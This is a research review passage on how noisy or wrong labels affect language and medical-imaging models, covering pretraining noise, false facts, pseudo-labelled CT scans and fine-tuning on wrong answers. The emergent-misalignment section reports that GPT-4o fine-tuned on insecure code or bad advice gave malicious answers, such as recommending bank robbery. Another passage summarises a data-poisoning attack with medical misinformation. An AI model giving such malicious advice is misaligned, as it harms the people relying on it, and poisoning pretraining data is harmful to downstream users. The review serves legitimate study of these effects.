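Other kinds of random text can make training fail altogether. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters and repeated each setting with 20 random seeds. It counted a run as diverged if the loss rose well above its previous minimum and stayed there for at least 600 steps. No run on clean text diverged.

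Noise did the most harm when its tokens came from a very small vocabulary, as they do in strings of digits and letters on real web pages. Inserting noise tokens between the words of a document did more harm than overwriting words. Noise harmed deeper models more. With inserted noise from a five-token vocabulary, a 35-layer model diverged in 15% of runs at a noise rate of 5%. The GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters had only 12 layers, and their noise came from the full vocabulary in separate blocks of text, so they were not trained under the worst conditions.

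In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced whole training sequences with random tokens. The loss of a 160-million-parameter model on clean text rose from 3.627 without noise to 3.818 with 50% noise.

Most of that increase probably comes from the smaller amount of clean text. Both models trained for 10,000 steps, so the noisy one trained on only half as much clean text. A model trained with 50% noise for 20,000 steps, which gave it about as much clean text as the noise-free model had in 10,000, reached a loss of 3.656. This reduced the gap from 0.191 to 0.029.

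Guo and colleagues reduced the damage by first training the model for 500 steps on artificial sequences from 1,000 small, randomly initialised recurrent networks. This lowered the loss by 0.057 at 50% noise and by 0.024 with no noise, so part of the gain does not depend on noise. The method also helped on real web text, especially on a noisier selection of pages full of listings, repeated templates and advertisements. These pages are poor training material because of that clutter, not because they are false.

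### A wrong answer after an ordinary question

Suppose the training text contains GSM8K's apple problem twice, once with the correct answer and once with the wrong one from the answer key:

- Marin and Nancy each eat four apples a day. How many do they eat in 30 days? 240
- Marin and Nancy each eat four apples a day. How many do they eat in 30 days? 150

The two lines are identical up to the answer, so the model cannot use the prefix to predict which answer will follow. As formally stated, Ru and colleagues' assumption requires only that no *pair* of prefix and next token occurs in both sources. The two lines meet this requirement at the answer, because 240 and 150 are different. But the proof needs the stronger condition that no prefix occurs in both sources, which the lines do not meet because they share a prefix.

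With a shared prefix, the best prediction becomes

P_m(w | x) = (1 − e)P_c(w | x) + eP_n(w | x),

where e is the share of the prefix's occurrences that come from the noisy source. If the problem appears ten times in the training text and eight copies have the wrong key, e is 80%. A model that simply matched these frequencies would give 150 a probability of 80%, even if the eight copies were a negligible part of the whole corpus. The average loss over billions of tokens would hardly change, so the measure that makes gibberish look harmless would also miss this error.

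A model does not have to match these frequencies. It may have learned multiplication from other text and favour 240 for that reason.

### Contradictory solutions and false facts

Direct evidence on mislabelled task data in pretraining is thin. The nearest experiments use artificial mathematics problems or deliberately false facts.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each with one correct and one wrong solution. In one version of the data the errors were random, and in another they followed a single false rule for each type of problem. A model that matched the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solution 50% of the probability.

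Models with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability when the errors were random, but only 48.8% when they followed a rule, with the rest going to all the other errors that the generator could have produced. The share for random errors would be 77.6% if it counted only the error in the training text, because the model also gives probability to errors it has never seen. When the models wrote solutions to 500 problems, they solved 52.8% after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with the false rules.

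The contrast persisted in models with up to 3.08 billion parameters, where the correct solution scored 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against a consistent rule. But models below 86 million parameters showed no preference for correct solutions on the original problems, and the correct solution was preferred to one false rule that changed only the first multiplication.

An isolated mistake in an answer key resembles the random errors, since knowing other answers does not help predict it. A misconception that annotators apply throughout a dataset is closer to the false rule. The image classifiers showed a similar difference when half their labels were wrong. Outside pretraining, *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) reports that making 30% of labels wrong lowered accuracy by 3.9 points with uniform errors and by 7.0 points with plausible ones.

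False statements can also displace facts that a model has already learned. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models on statements about 52 facts, some of them changed to plausible falsehoods (such as 78 for the atomic number of gold, which is 79). When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to between 27% and 33% when half were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were. The extra training text consisted entirely of statements about these facts, so the share that was false is closer to e, the error rate for a particular question, than to the noise rate of a web corpus.

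A very small amount of false text may be enough to make a model's output harmful if the text concentrates on one subject. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted medical misinformation in a widely used pretraining dataset. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the data increased harmful completions by 4.8% on prompts designed to elicit them, while scores on standard benchmarks did not change. The attack was simulated, and ordinary label errors are less coordinated.

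Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, also found that a broad benchmark can miss the damage. They trained eight existing models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", and trained matched controls on the true versions. When asked directly, the models trained on false statements preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. Yet one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, scored only 0.31 points below its control on MMLU, a difference that could easily be chance. Its score was 4.39 points lower than before the extra training, but the control's score had fallen by nearly as much.

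The false facts affected decisions much less consistently than they affected direct answers. In a game, the models answered seven yes-or-no questions about which group of cities contained a country's capital, and a fixed rule used the answers to choose one of eight cities. The rule chose the false capital 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the controls. Overall accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because a mix of true and false answers often led to a third city.

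## Medical scans: pretraining on labels that other models made

Models now draw many of the labels in large medical-scan datasets, and new models are then trained on those labels. In the main experiment on this practice, poor labels clearly hurt networks used without fine-tuning, but made little difference to networks first fine-tuned on clean labels.

### Why models label scans

In segmentation, the label is a mask that marks every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) belonging to an organ or tumour. Jaus, Marinov and colleagues estimate in *Good Enough?* that a radiologist would need over 12,000 hours to label one recent dataset by hand, even at ten minutes per mask.

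Dataset builders therefore often let a model draw the masks and ask people to correct them. *How Well Do Supervised 3D Models Transfer to Medical Imaging Tasks?* (2025) describes this process for AbdomenAtlas 1.1, a collection of 9,262 CT scans with over 251,000 masks. Six junior radiologists, supervised by four senior ones, revised the model's masks. The model was then trained on the revisions, and the cycle repeated until the radiologists found nothing major to change. They concentrated on the most important scans and regions, so errors elsewhere could pass into the next round of training.

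A model's first draft can also sway the person correcting it, especially where an organ's boundary has low contrast. *WORD* (2021) gives this as a reason for drawing all the masks in its dataset from scratch.

### Seven sets of labels for the same scans

Jaus and colleagues had seven models relabel four datasets of abdominal CT scans and used the published masks as the reference. They trained nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation network, on four fifths of each dataset and had it label the remaining fifth, repeating this until every scan was labelled. TotalSegmentator and four sizes of STU-Net labelled the scans without training on these datasets. MedSAM, which outlines the object inside a given box, received a box around each reference mask in every slice.

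The Dice score measures how well two masks A and B overlap:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

where the bars count voxels. Identical masks score 100%. The table gives the average Dice score of the new labels against the reference for three of the datasets.

| Labelling model | WORD, 100 scans | CT-1K, 1,000 scans | AbdomenAtlas, 5,200 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net | 83.7% | 95.2% | 90.6% |
| TotalSegmentator | 79.3% | 91.9% | 86.6% |
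| STU-Net, largest | 77.2% | 92.2% | 85.8% |
| STU-Net, smallest | 74.8% | 91.5% | 83.2% |
| MedSAM | 56.8% | 72.9% | 39.4% |

MedSAM did worst because it processes flat slices, and its outlines fit together badly when stacked into a solid shape.

The reference masks in CT-1K and AbdomenAtlas began as model predictions that radiologists revised, so a labelling model that repeats the earlier models' mistakes will score higher than it should.

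### Direct use and pretraining

Jaus and colleagues then trained the same type of network on each set of labels, using 80% of the scans, and tested it on the other 20% against the reference masks. Better labels produced better networks, but the gains shrank as the labels approached the reference. On AbdomenAtlas, performance levelled off early, while on the two smallest datasets, improving labels that were already good still helped considerably. Jaus and colleagues suggest that a large number of scans compensates for imperfect labels. The datasets also differ in which organs they label and in how people made the reference masks, so size may not be the only reason.

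For the pretraining test, they fine-tuned each network on one of two datasets with clean labels, SegTHOR (organs in the chest) or FLARE (organs in the abdomen). Most of the pretrained networks did significantly better than a network trained only on the clean data, and training that network for twice as long did not help. But the quality of the pretraining labels no longer seemed to matter, since networks pretrained on MedSAM's labels did about as well as those pretrained on much better ones. Pretraining improved segmentation of the pancreas and trachea more than segmentation of the liver, whichever model had made the labels.

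Jaus and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a network the general structure of the body and that fine-tuning teaches it the precise outlines. They recommend spending experts' time on the fine-tuning data. But they publish the trained networks' scores only as graphs, and their significance test compares pretraining with no pretraining, not good labels with bad ones, so label quality could still have a small effect.

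MedSAM's labels were also less misleading than one might expect from a Dice score of 39.4%. The boxes came from the reference masks, so each label was for the right organ in roughly the right place, and the errors were mostly in the outline. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of pretraining on labels that name the wrong organ or mark a tumour that isn't there.

*MiTHras* (2026) did test wrong classes, on microscope images of dividing cells and cells that resemble them. Swapping 9.2% of the model-made pretraining labels lowered the average F1 score over eight evaluations only from 0.769 to 0.764. But the labelling classifier had given half of the swapped labels a probability of only 50% to 60%, so some were probably wrong before the swap.

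### Flipped and uncertain findings

*GreenRFM* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) is a foundation model for scans. Its labels list findings such as gallstones or a fracture, and mark each one as present, absent or uncertain. "Uncertain" includes findings that the radiologist's report does not mention. The researchers changed up to 100% of the labels of a given kind.

The scans in this test came from Merlin, a Stanford collection of about 25,500 abdominal CT scans with two sets of labels. To make the official set, Blankemeier, Kumar and colleagues (2024, *Merlin*) chose 30 findings with the help of three radiologists, searched the radiology reports for phrases such as "no ascites" (no fluid in the abdomen), and reviewed the results by hand. Li and colleagues made the other set by having Doubao, a ByteDance language model, read each report and mark the same findings. They say the stress test changed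 "the Merlin training labels", which could mean either set. Both sets are based on radiologists' reports rather than on a model's reading of the scans.

A radiologist checked 565 of Doubao's labels against excerpts from the reports. Of the 340 findings that the radiologist considered present, Doubao had marked 233 present, 82 uncertain and 25 absent. It had marked only 3 of the 171 absent findings as present, so it missed findings much more often than it reported false ones. The radiologist did not look at the scans, so this audit could not detect mistakes in the reports.

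GreenRFM trains in two stages. In the first, an image network learns to predict the findings from the scan, and a text network learns to predict them from the report. In the second, the two networks learn to match scans with reports, as in CLIP, while continuing to predict the findings. The table gives the average AUROC on unaltered test labels.

| Change to the training labels | Share changed | After stage 1 | After stage 2, zero-shot |
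|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.856 | 0.835 |
| Present and absent flipped | 20% | 0.795 | 0.810 |
| Present and absent flipped | 40% | 0.529 | 0.775 |
| Present and absent flipped | 60% | 0.416 | 0.767 |
| Present and absent flipped | 100% | 0.135 | 0.826 |
| Uncertain changed to absent | 100% | 0.828 | 0.825 |
| Uncertain changed to present | 20% | 0.780 | 0.798 |
| Uncertain changed to present | 100% | 0.785 | 0.797 |
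| Uncertain changed to either at random | 100% | 0.770 | 0.799 |

Flipping confirmed labels did the most harm once the rate reached 40%. At 20%, changing uncertain labels to "present" did about as much harm as flipping confirmed ones. Changing uncertain labels to "absent" did little harm, presumably because findings left out of a report are usually absent. This is reassuring for labels from language models, if they tend to miss findings as Doubao did.

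The AUROC of 0.135 means the network's answers were reversed. Swapping them would give 0.865, so the network had learned to recognise the findings as well as ever but labelled them the opposite way. The most information is lost when about 50% of the labels are wrong, because a label then no longer indicates whether the finding is present.

Stage 2 recovered much of the loss, probably because the reports were unaltered. When every label was flipped, the text network may also have learned the reversed meanings, and the two reversals would cancel when the model compared a scan with a text prompt. So the recovery to 0.826 doesn't show that the model tolerates wrong labels in general. The results at 40% and 60% are a better guide, and there the final AUROC was 0.06 to 0.07 below the clean result.

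### Errors that cluster where the labelling model is weak

These flips were random, like most of the changes in the ImageNet and YFCC15M experiments, whereas a model's own mistakes cluster in the kinds of example it handles badly, such as thin objects, edges and surfaces without texture. Ren (2026), in *MIND*, calls these mistakes model-induced label noise. Ren studied three-dimensional indoor scenes, but faint organ boundaries in medical scans could cause the same problem.

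Many methods for noisy labels estimate a transition matrix T, in which T_ij is the probability that an example of class i gets label j. Methods that use a single matrix for the whole dataset assume that this probability is the same for every example of class i. Suppose a model labels 1,000 voxels of a pancreas and gets 18 of the 900 interior voxels (2%) and 82 of the 100 boundary voxels wrong. The overall error rate is 10%, so a correction based on that figure would greatly underestimate the error rate at the boundary.

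Other methods give less weight to labels that the network being trained assigns a low probability. But a network can learn errors that are clustered, as happened with the crowd workers' errors in the tweets. These methods then give more weight to the errors than to correct labels in the same region.

MIND instead mixes several matrices:

T(x) = Σ_k ω_k(x)·T^(k).

Each T^(k) describes the errors in one kind of region, and ω_k(x) measures how strongly example x belongs to it. In one test, a labelling model got about 40% of the labels wrong. Ren scored the trained networks by mIoU, the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over classes. Ordinary training reached 33.2%, and a loss function designed to resist noise reached 31.2%. MIND reached 40.6% with 16 matrices, but only 34.1% with one. On a second dataset, the same loss function reached 18.0%,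 half the score of ordinary training.

MIND has no clean labels, so it estimates its matrices by treating the network's own predictions as the truth. If the network has fully learned an error, its prediction matches the wrong label and the matrix records no mistake.

### The circularity argument

The same difficulty affects any model that checks labels. The argument has four steps:

1. The checking model learned from data similar to the data behind the labels.
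2. It therefore makes some of the same errors.
3. It flags a label only when its own answer is different.
4. It therefore cannot flag the errors it shares.

Training one model on another's labels makes the two similar. Other pairs of models vary in how similar they are, but they can share errors even with no known connection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has described a link between the models.

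Zero-shot relabelling flags only labels that differ from the model's prediction, but some methods can also flag a wrong label that the model predicts with low confidence. *Quality-Guided Semi-Supervised Learning for Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) expresses doubt that checking confidence helps much with systematic errors, since a model's confidence comes from the same internal representations as its mistakes.

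The evidence that shared errors can be detected is mixed so far. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained a detector on the internal activity of two language models to find false claims that both had accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on familiar datasets but only about 0.65 on new ones. They also asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they share an error, and we can tell without an answer key. But this check misses errors when the models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

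So the argument holds for a checker that relies on disagreement alone, but it does not show that shared errors are impossible to find. For example, a dataset with two possible classes might have 10,000 labels, of which 300 are wrong. The checker agrees with 120 of the wrong labels and disputes the other 180, along with 400 correct ones.

| | Wrong labels | Labels the checker disputes |
|---|---|---|
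| Original dataset | 300 | 580 |
| After perfect human review of the flags | 120 | 400, all correct |
| After automatic replacement | 520 | 0 |

Human review of the flagged labels, like the experts' review of the factual-consistency datasets, corrects 180 labels, or 60% of the errors. Automatic replacement corrects the same 180 but makes 400 correct labels wrong, so the dataset ends up with more errors than it started with. After automatic replacement, the checker agrees with every label, so running it again would flag none of the remaining errors.

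A new model trained on these labels may learn their remaining errors. In work on retinal images, *Pseudo-Label Foreground Quality Weighting for Domain-Generalized Fundus Image Segmentation* (2026) warns that a student network can reproduce its teacher's errors if training treats all the teacher's labels as equally reliable. But the new model can still score higher than the one that made its labels. Ren used labels from OpenSeg, an image-and-text model that scored 43.2% on indoor scenes. A model trained on those labels in the ordinary way scored 44.2%, and one trained with MIND scored 51.3%.

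### Diverse models, outside evidence and human samples

An obvious reply is to use a checker that makes different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim, and it also applies to a dataset and a checker with two possible labels:

share of joint errors = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors. In the example, the dataset is wrong on 3% of the labels and the checker on 5.2% (120 errors shared with the dataset plus 400 of its own). If their errors were independent, they would share about 16. They share 120, which implies a correlation of 0.28, close to the average of 0.25 that Gorbett and colleagues measured between the text answers of open-weight models.

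Choosing models from different families did little to reduce joint acceptance of false claims. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A possible reason is that a less correlated partner makes more errors.

Adding more models also has limits, because their errors can be correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine language models. By a standard formula, k models with average correlation φ are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes, or 2.18 in this case. On 5.1% of the items, all nine models were wrong. Correlated errors could also mislead researchers who compare anatomy-segmentation models by consensus because they have no expert masks,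 as in *In search of truth* (2025).

Outside evidence is information that did not come from the labelling model or a similar one. For one liver dataset, Li and colleagues used labels based on examination of the tissue after surgery, which can contradict every model that uses only the scan. A radiologist's report is also outside evidence for a model that reads images, but extracting labels from it can introduce new errors. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the rule-based software used to label two large X-ray datasets is unreliable with phrases such as "no evidence of pneumonia". A model that learns to reproduce those errors can score well on test labels from the same software.

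A separate model trained to judge masks is a partial substitute. In *Large-Scale Label Quality Assessment for Medical Segmentation via a Vision-Language Judge*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained one on over four million scored pairs of images and masks. Its scores had a correlation of 0.902 with the masks' true Dice scores, and it found many poor labels in public datasets. But it needs trustworthy reference masks to learn from, so someone still has to make sure those masks are correct.

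People can estimate how many errors the models share if they also check a random sample of the unflagged labels. In the example, 120 of the 9,420 unflagged labels are wrong. A random sample of 500 would contain about six errors, which suggests that between 40 and 250 of the unflagged labels are wrong. The sample would show that the checker had missed some errors, but not where the rest are.

The people who check the sample need to agree on what counts as an error. When radiologists in China reread 554 chest scans labelled as showing a hiatal hernia (part of the stomach pushing up into the chest), they considered only 188 reportable under local practice. Li and colleagues treat this as a difference in reporting conventions, so a reviewer who counted the other 366 labels as errors would be measuring that difference rather than mistakes in the labels.

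## Fine-tuning language models on wrong answers

In the medical experiments, fine-tuning on clean labels largely made up for poor labels in pretraining. When the fine-tuning labels are wrong, the reported damage varies widely. GPT-4o still answered about nine in ten questions acceptably after training on data that was half wrong, while a smaller code model lost three quarters of its score when 15% of its labels were wrong.

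### Mixtures of right and wrong advice

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on questions and answers about coding, finance, health and law. Each training set had 6,000 examples, of which 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% had wrong answers. The wrong answers in each set were either all obvious or all subtle, except in coding, where they were always obvious. After training on legal data in which most answers were subtly wrong, one model answered that US patents go to the first person to invent, although the United States now gives priority to the first to file.

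A language model then graded answers to new questions in the same field on a five-step scale from "excellent" to "dangerous". To measure harmful behaviour, a judge scored answers to questions outside the field on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (evil). The "evil rate" is the share that scored 4 or 5. The table gives the results of training on the obviously wrong answers.

| Wrong answers in training | Coding, poor or dangerous | Finance, poor or dangerous | Health, poor or dangerous | Law, poor or dangerous | Finance, evil rate | Law, evil rate |
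|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 9% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 29% | 58% | 56% | 41% | 9.5% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 49% | 85% | 77% | 90% | 22.5% | 29.7% |

The evil rate for coding was zero in every mixture. The published evil rates for health are identical to those for finance, apparently by mistake, so the table omits the health rates.

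Subtle errors did almost no damage when they made up to 50% of the training answers, and at 50% the fine-tuned models gave no poor or dangerous answers. At 90%, subtle errors were about as harmful as obvious ones on questions within the field, and the evil rate was higher than with obvious errors, at 38.9% for finance and 46.5% for law.

Ouyang and colleagues conclude that 10% to 25% of wrong data causes a dramatic drop in performance, but their own tables show the steep change when only 10% to 25% of the data is *correct*. They may have mixed up the two figures.

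One measure did fall sharply when 10% of the training answers were wrong. In finance, the share of "excellent" answers dropped from 89% before fine-tuning to 16% afterwards. But the share was about the same, 17%, when half the training answers were wrong, so the errors probably didn't cause the fall. Fine-tuning on this kind of answer may have lowered the grades by itself. The experiment did not include a model fine-tuned only on correct answers, which would have tested this.

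### Emergent misalignment

The evil rate is a test for emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad answers changes a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, credit the discovery to Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports the same effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), an affected model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so the effect differs from a jailbreak.

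Wang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to ordinary advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, car maintenance and mathematics, and write sets of correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. After fine-tuning another copy of GPT-4o on one set of answers, they asked it 44 test questions and counted the replies that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers led to such replies, and no set of correct answers did. For example, when asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice began its list with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

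To explain this, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, became more active in all the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining. Imitating a character who gives bad advice makes the wrong training answers more probable, so fine-tuning makes the model imitate that character more, including the rest of its behaviour.

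Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of right and wrong answers. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but only at 75% for insecure code. The feature was already more active when 5% of the answers were wrong. Ouyang and colleagues found an evil rate of zero even when 50% were wrong. Wang and colleagues sampled repeatedly, whereas Ouyang and colleagues took only the model's most likely answer to each question, which would miss malicious answers that a model gives occasionally.

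The misalignment is also easy to reverse. Training the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps, with four examples per step, cut its misalignment to 0.1%. Training it on correct health advice cut the misalignment to 0.5%.

### Deliberately bad advice and ordinary mistakes

GPT-4o wrote all of this wrong advice because it was told to, so a single character who gives bad advice could account for every answer. The mistakes of careless or confused annotators have no common source like this.

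Wang and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned GPT-4o on human data, including 6,000 functions with security flaws from public code and 5,039 low-quality answers to mathematics questions. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but those models were also incoherent. One, trained on harmless Python functions, suggested urinating on the lawn every morning to assert dominance over a neighbour. When Wang and colleagues excluded models that were too incoherent, misalignment was below 1% for every dataset. Models trained on flawed data were only slightly and inconsistently worse than those trained on good data, and the feature for questionable characters was not very active.

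In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activated persona features in four open-weight models, and found recurring stories of villainy and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial instructions and responses based on the same content did.

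Deliberately bad advice is a poor substitute for ordinary annotation mistakes when the concern is malicious behaviour. It better represents sabotage, or a dataset written by a misaligned model. Wang and colleagues do not rule out that human data could cause emergent misalignment, especially if the data is clearly malicious.

### Wrong labels compared with typing and grammar errors

Ordinary mistakes can still make a model worse at its task. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Li and Sen (2026) fine-tuned three models on sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation, using 10,000 to 20,000 examples and altering 20, 30 or 40% of them. For label noise, they reversed a review's sentiment label or substituted an unrelated answer or translation. For typing and grammar noise, they left the labels alone and added errors to the input. They added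 no errors to the test sets. They measured accuracy for sentiment, F1 for question answering and BLEU for translation.

| Task and model | No added noise | 20% wrong labels | 40% wrong labels | 40% with typing errors | 40% with grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 75.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Sentiment, Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 57.7 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| Sentiment, Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 85.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
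| Questions, GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 31.6 | 44.0 | 35.7 |
| Questions, Qwen2-0.5B | 68.0 | 60.9 | 49.7 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| Questions, Llama-2-7B | 85.7 | 79.0 | 73.9 | 83.7 | 86.5 |
| Translation, GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Translation, Qwen2-0.5B | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Translation, Llama-2-7B | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

Wrong labels did the most damage in every row. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because typing errors affected only about one word in ten of an altered example, while a wrong label replaced the whole answer.

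Individual figures are also unreliable. When Li and Sen repeated the Llama-2 sentiment run at 40% wrong labels with three other random seeds, accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. Accuracy also depends partly on which labels are flipped. GPT-2's 75.5% comes from flipping labels selected for their influence on the model, whereas flipping random ones gave 82.3%.

Li and Sen then compared each noisy model with its clean counterpart layer by layer. The early layers, which contain little information about the task, changed little. Most of the change was in the later layers, where the model computes its answer. Attention, which controls how much each token draws on the others, also stayed much the same.

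Some of the internal change did not affect the models' answers. Li and Sen used a similarity measure that equals 1 when two models arrange the same examples in the same pattern. Pairs of clean models with different seeds scored at least 0.89. For Qwen2 with 40% of its sentiment labels flipped, the final layer scored 0.26 on reviews whose predicted sentiment had changed, and only 0.61 even on those whose prediction had stayed the same.

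### The price of a wrong row

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured the effect of label errors as the number of correct training rows that would give the same accuracy. They fine-tuned Laya, a classifier with about 395 million parameters that reads a message and picks an option, such as the department that should handle it. A language model wrote the 2,818 training rows and 1,065 test items. For each one, the same model had to choose the intended answer again without seeing it.

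Khan and Misri corrupted the training labels in two ways. For random errors, they replaced the correct label with any other option at random. For confusable errors, they always used the wrong option that models trained on clean labels were most likely to choose, so every mislabelled login question was labelled as a password question.

| Training labels | Accuracy | Equivalent number of correct rows |
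|---|---|---|
| No added errors | 86.9% | 2,818 |
| 10% random errors | 86.7% | not estimated |
| 20% random errors | 83.5% | 1,098 |
| 20% confusable errors | 79.4% | 455 |
| 40% random errors | 78.1% | not estimated |

They calculated the last column by training on smaller sets of correct rows, fitting a curve to the results and finding how many correct rows would match the noisy model's accuracy. At the 20% rate, 548 rows were wrong and 2,270 were right. The random errors cancelled the benefit of about 1,170 correct rows, or roughly two per wrong row. The confusable errors cancelled the benefit of more than three per wrong row. Deleting the wrong rows would have been far better than keeping them, since training on 2,108 correct rows alone gave 87.0% accuracy.

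These rates are rough because each noisy result comes from a single run, and the curve is so flat near the top that a small change in accuracy corresponds to hundreds of rows. But the measured points support the general size of the effect. Fine-tuning on only 564 correct rows gave an average accuracy of 79.8%, about the same as fine-tuning on the full set with confusable errors.

Confusable errors may do more harm because they resemble the right answer, or because all the errors in a class give the same wrong option. No run separated these two explanations. Some of the real errors language models make seem to be confusable. A second language model disagreed with 3.5% of the test labels. In 33 disagreements over named options, it chose the confusable option 16 times, compared with about nine expected from random choice. At an error rate of 3.5%, Khan and Misri estimate a loss of 0.1 points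 if the errors are random and 1.3 points if they are confusable.

### Why the reported tolerances differ

The effect of wrong answers depends partly on how much the model must learn from the labels. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave acceptable answers to at least 96% of the questions in every field, so wrong answers had to override what it had already learned. Laya started at 69.4% and needed the training rows to improve.

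The size of the dataset matters as well. With 20% random errors, Laya lost 3.4 points when trained on all the rows and 5.6 when trained on half of them. Zhao, Fard and Wu (2025), in *MANTRA*, found large losses on a set of only 700 examples, in which models had to classify the purpose of changes to code. With 15% of the labels wrong, five models lost between 7 and 14 points of F1. (The test set had just 88 examples, so a single answer moves the score by about a point.)

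Label noise can also affect models of similar size very differently. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the same models to summarize code after replacing some of the training summaries with random tokens. At a noise rate of 15%, StarCoder2-7B's BLEU score fell only from 14.7 to 13.6, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's fell from 10.9 to 2.7. Qwen's score was already down to 6.7 at a noise rate of 5%.

Finally, a test can hide the damage if its labels contain the same errors as the training data. The crowd-labelled tweets are an example, and pretrained models showed limited robustness to the human noise in them. All four studies of noisy fine-tuning left their test data uncorrupted. However, the same language model produced Laya's training rows and test items, so any mistake that its own check missed could appear in both.

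### Weighting annotators by reliability

Many datasets record who gave each label. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, use this information to reduce the influence of unreliable annotators without any checked labels. For a task with K possible labels, they give the probability that annotator i labels example x as y by

P(y | x, i) = β_i·P_θ(y | x) + (1 − β_i)/K.

Here P_θ(y | x) is the language model's probability for label y given input x, and β_i, between 0 and 1, is the annotator's estimated reliability, where 0 means the annotator is guessing. Training adjusts the model and all the β values together to maximize the probability of the observed labels. An annotator's β rises when the model gives their labels a higher probability than chance, and falls when it gives them a lower one.

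Differentiating the logarithm of this formula shows how the weighting works. Each label pulls on the model as it would in ordinary training, multiplied by

w = β_i·P_θ / (β_i·P_θ + (1 − β_i)/K).

Suppose there are four possible labels and the model gives the observed label a probability of 0.1. That label keeps 78% of its usual influence on training if the annotator's β is 0.9, but only 4% if β is 0.1.

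Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on crowd workers' labels with Flan-T5 models. The table gives the accuracy of the version with 250 million parameters. "Best alternative" is the best of ordinary training, majority vote and the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each annotator's error rates before training.

| Dataset | One label each, ordinary | One label each, REALM | All labels, best alternative | All labels, REALM | Correct labels |
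|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks | 84.7% | 92.4% | 91.6% | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| Toxic comments | 63.7% | 67.8% | 70.8% | 73.1% | 74.4% |
| Film-review sentiment | 84.2% | 87.0% | 88.6% | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Emotions | 62.1% | 62.5% | 61.6% | 61.5% | 70.2% |

REALM helps most when each example has only one label, because majority voting needs several. It made no real difference on the emotions dataset, whose trained raters were about equally good. The other gains are probably larger than a typical project would see, because Ghiasvand and colleagues kept only the most and least accurate workers in each dataset.

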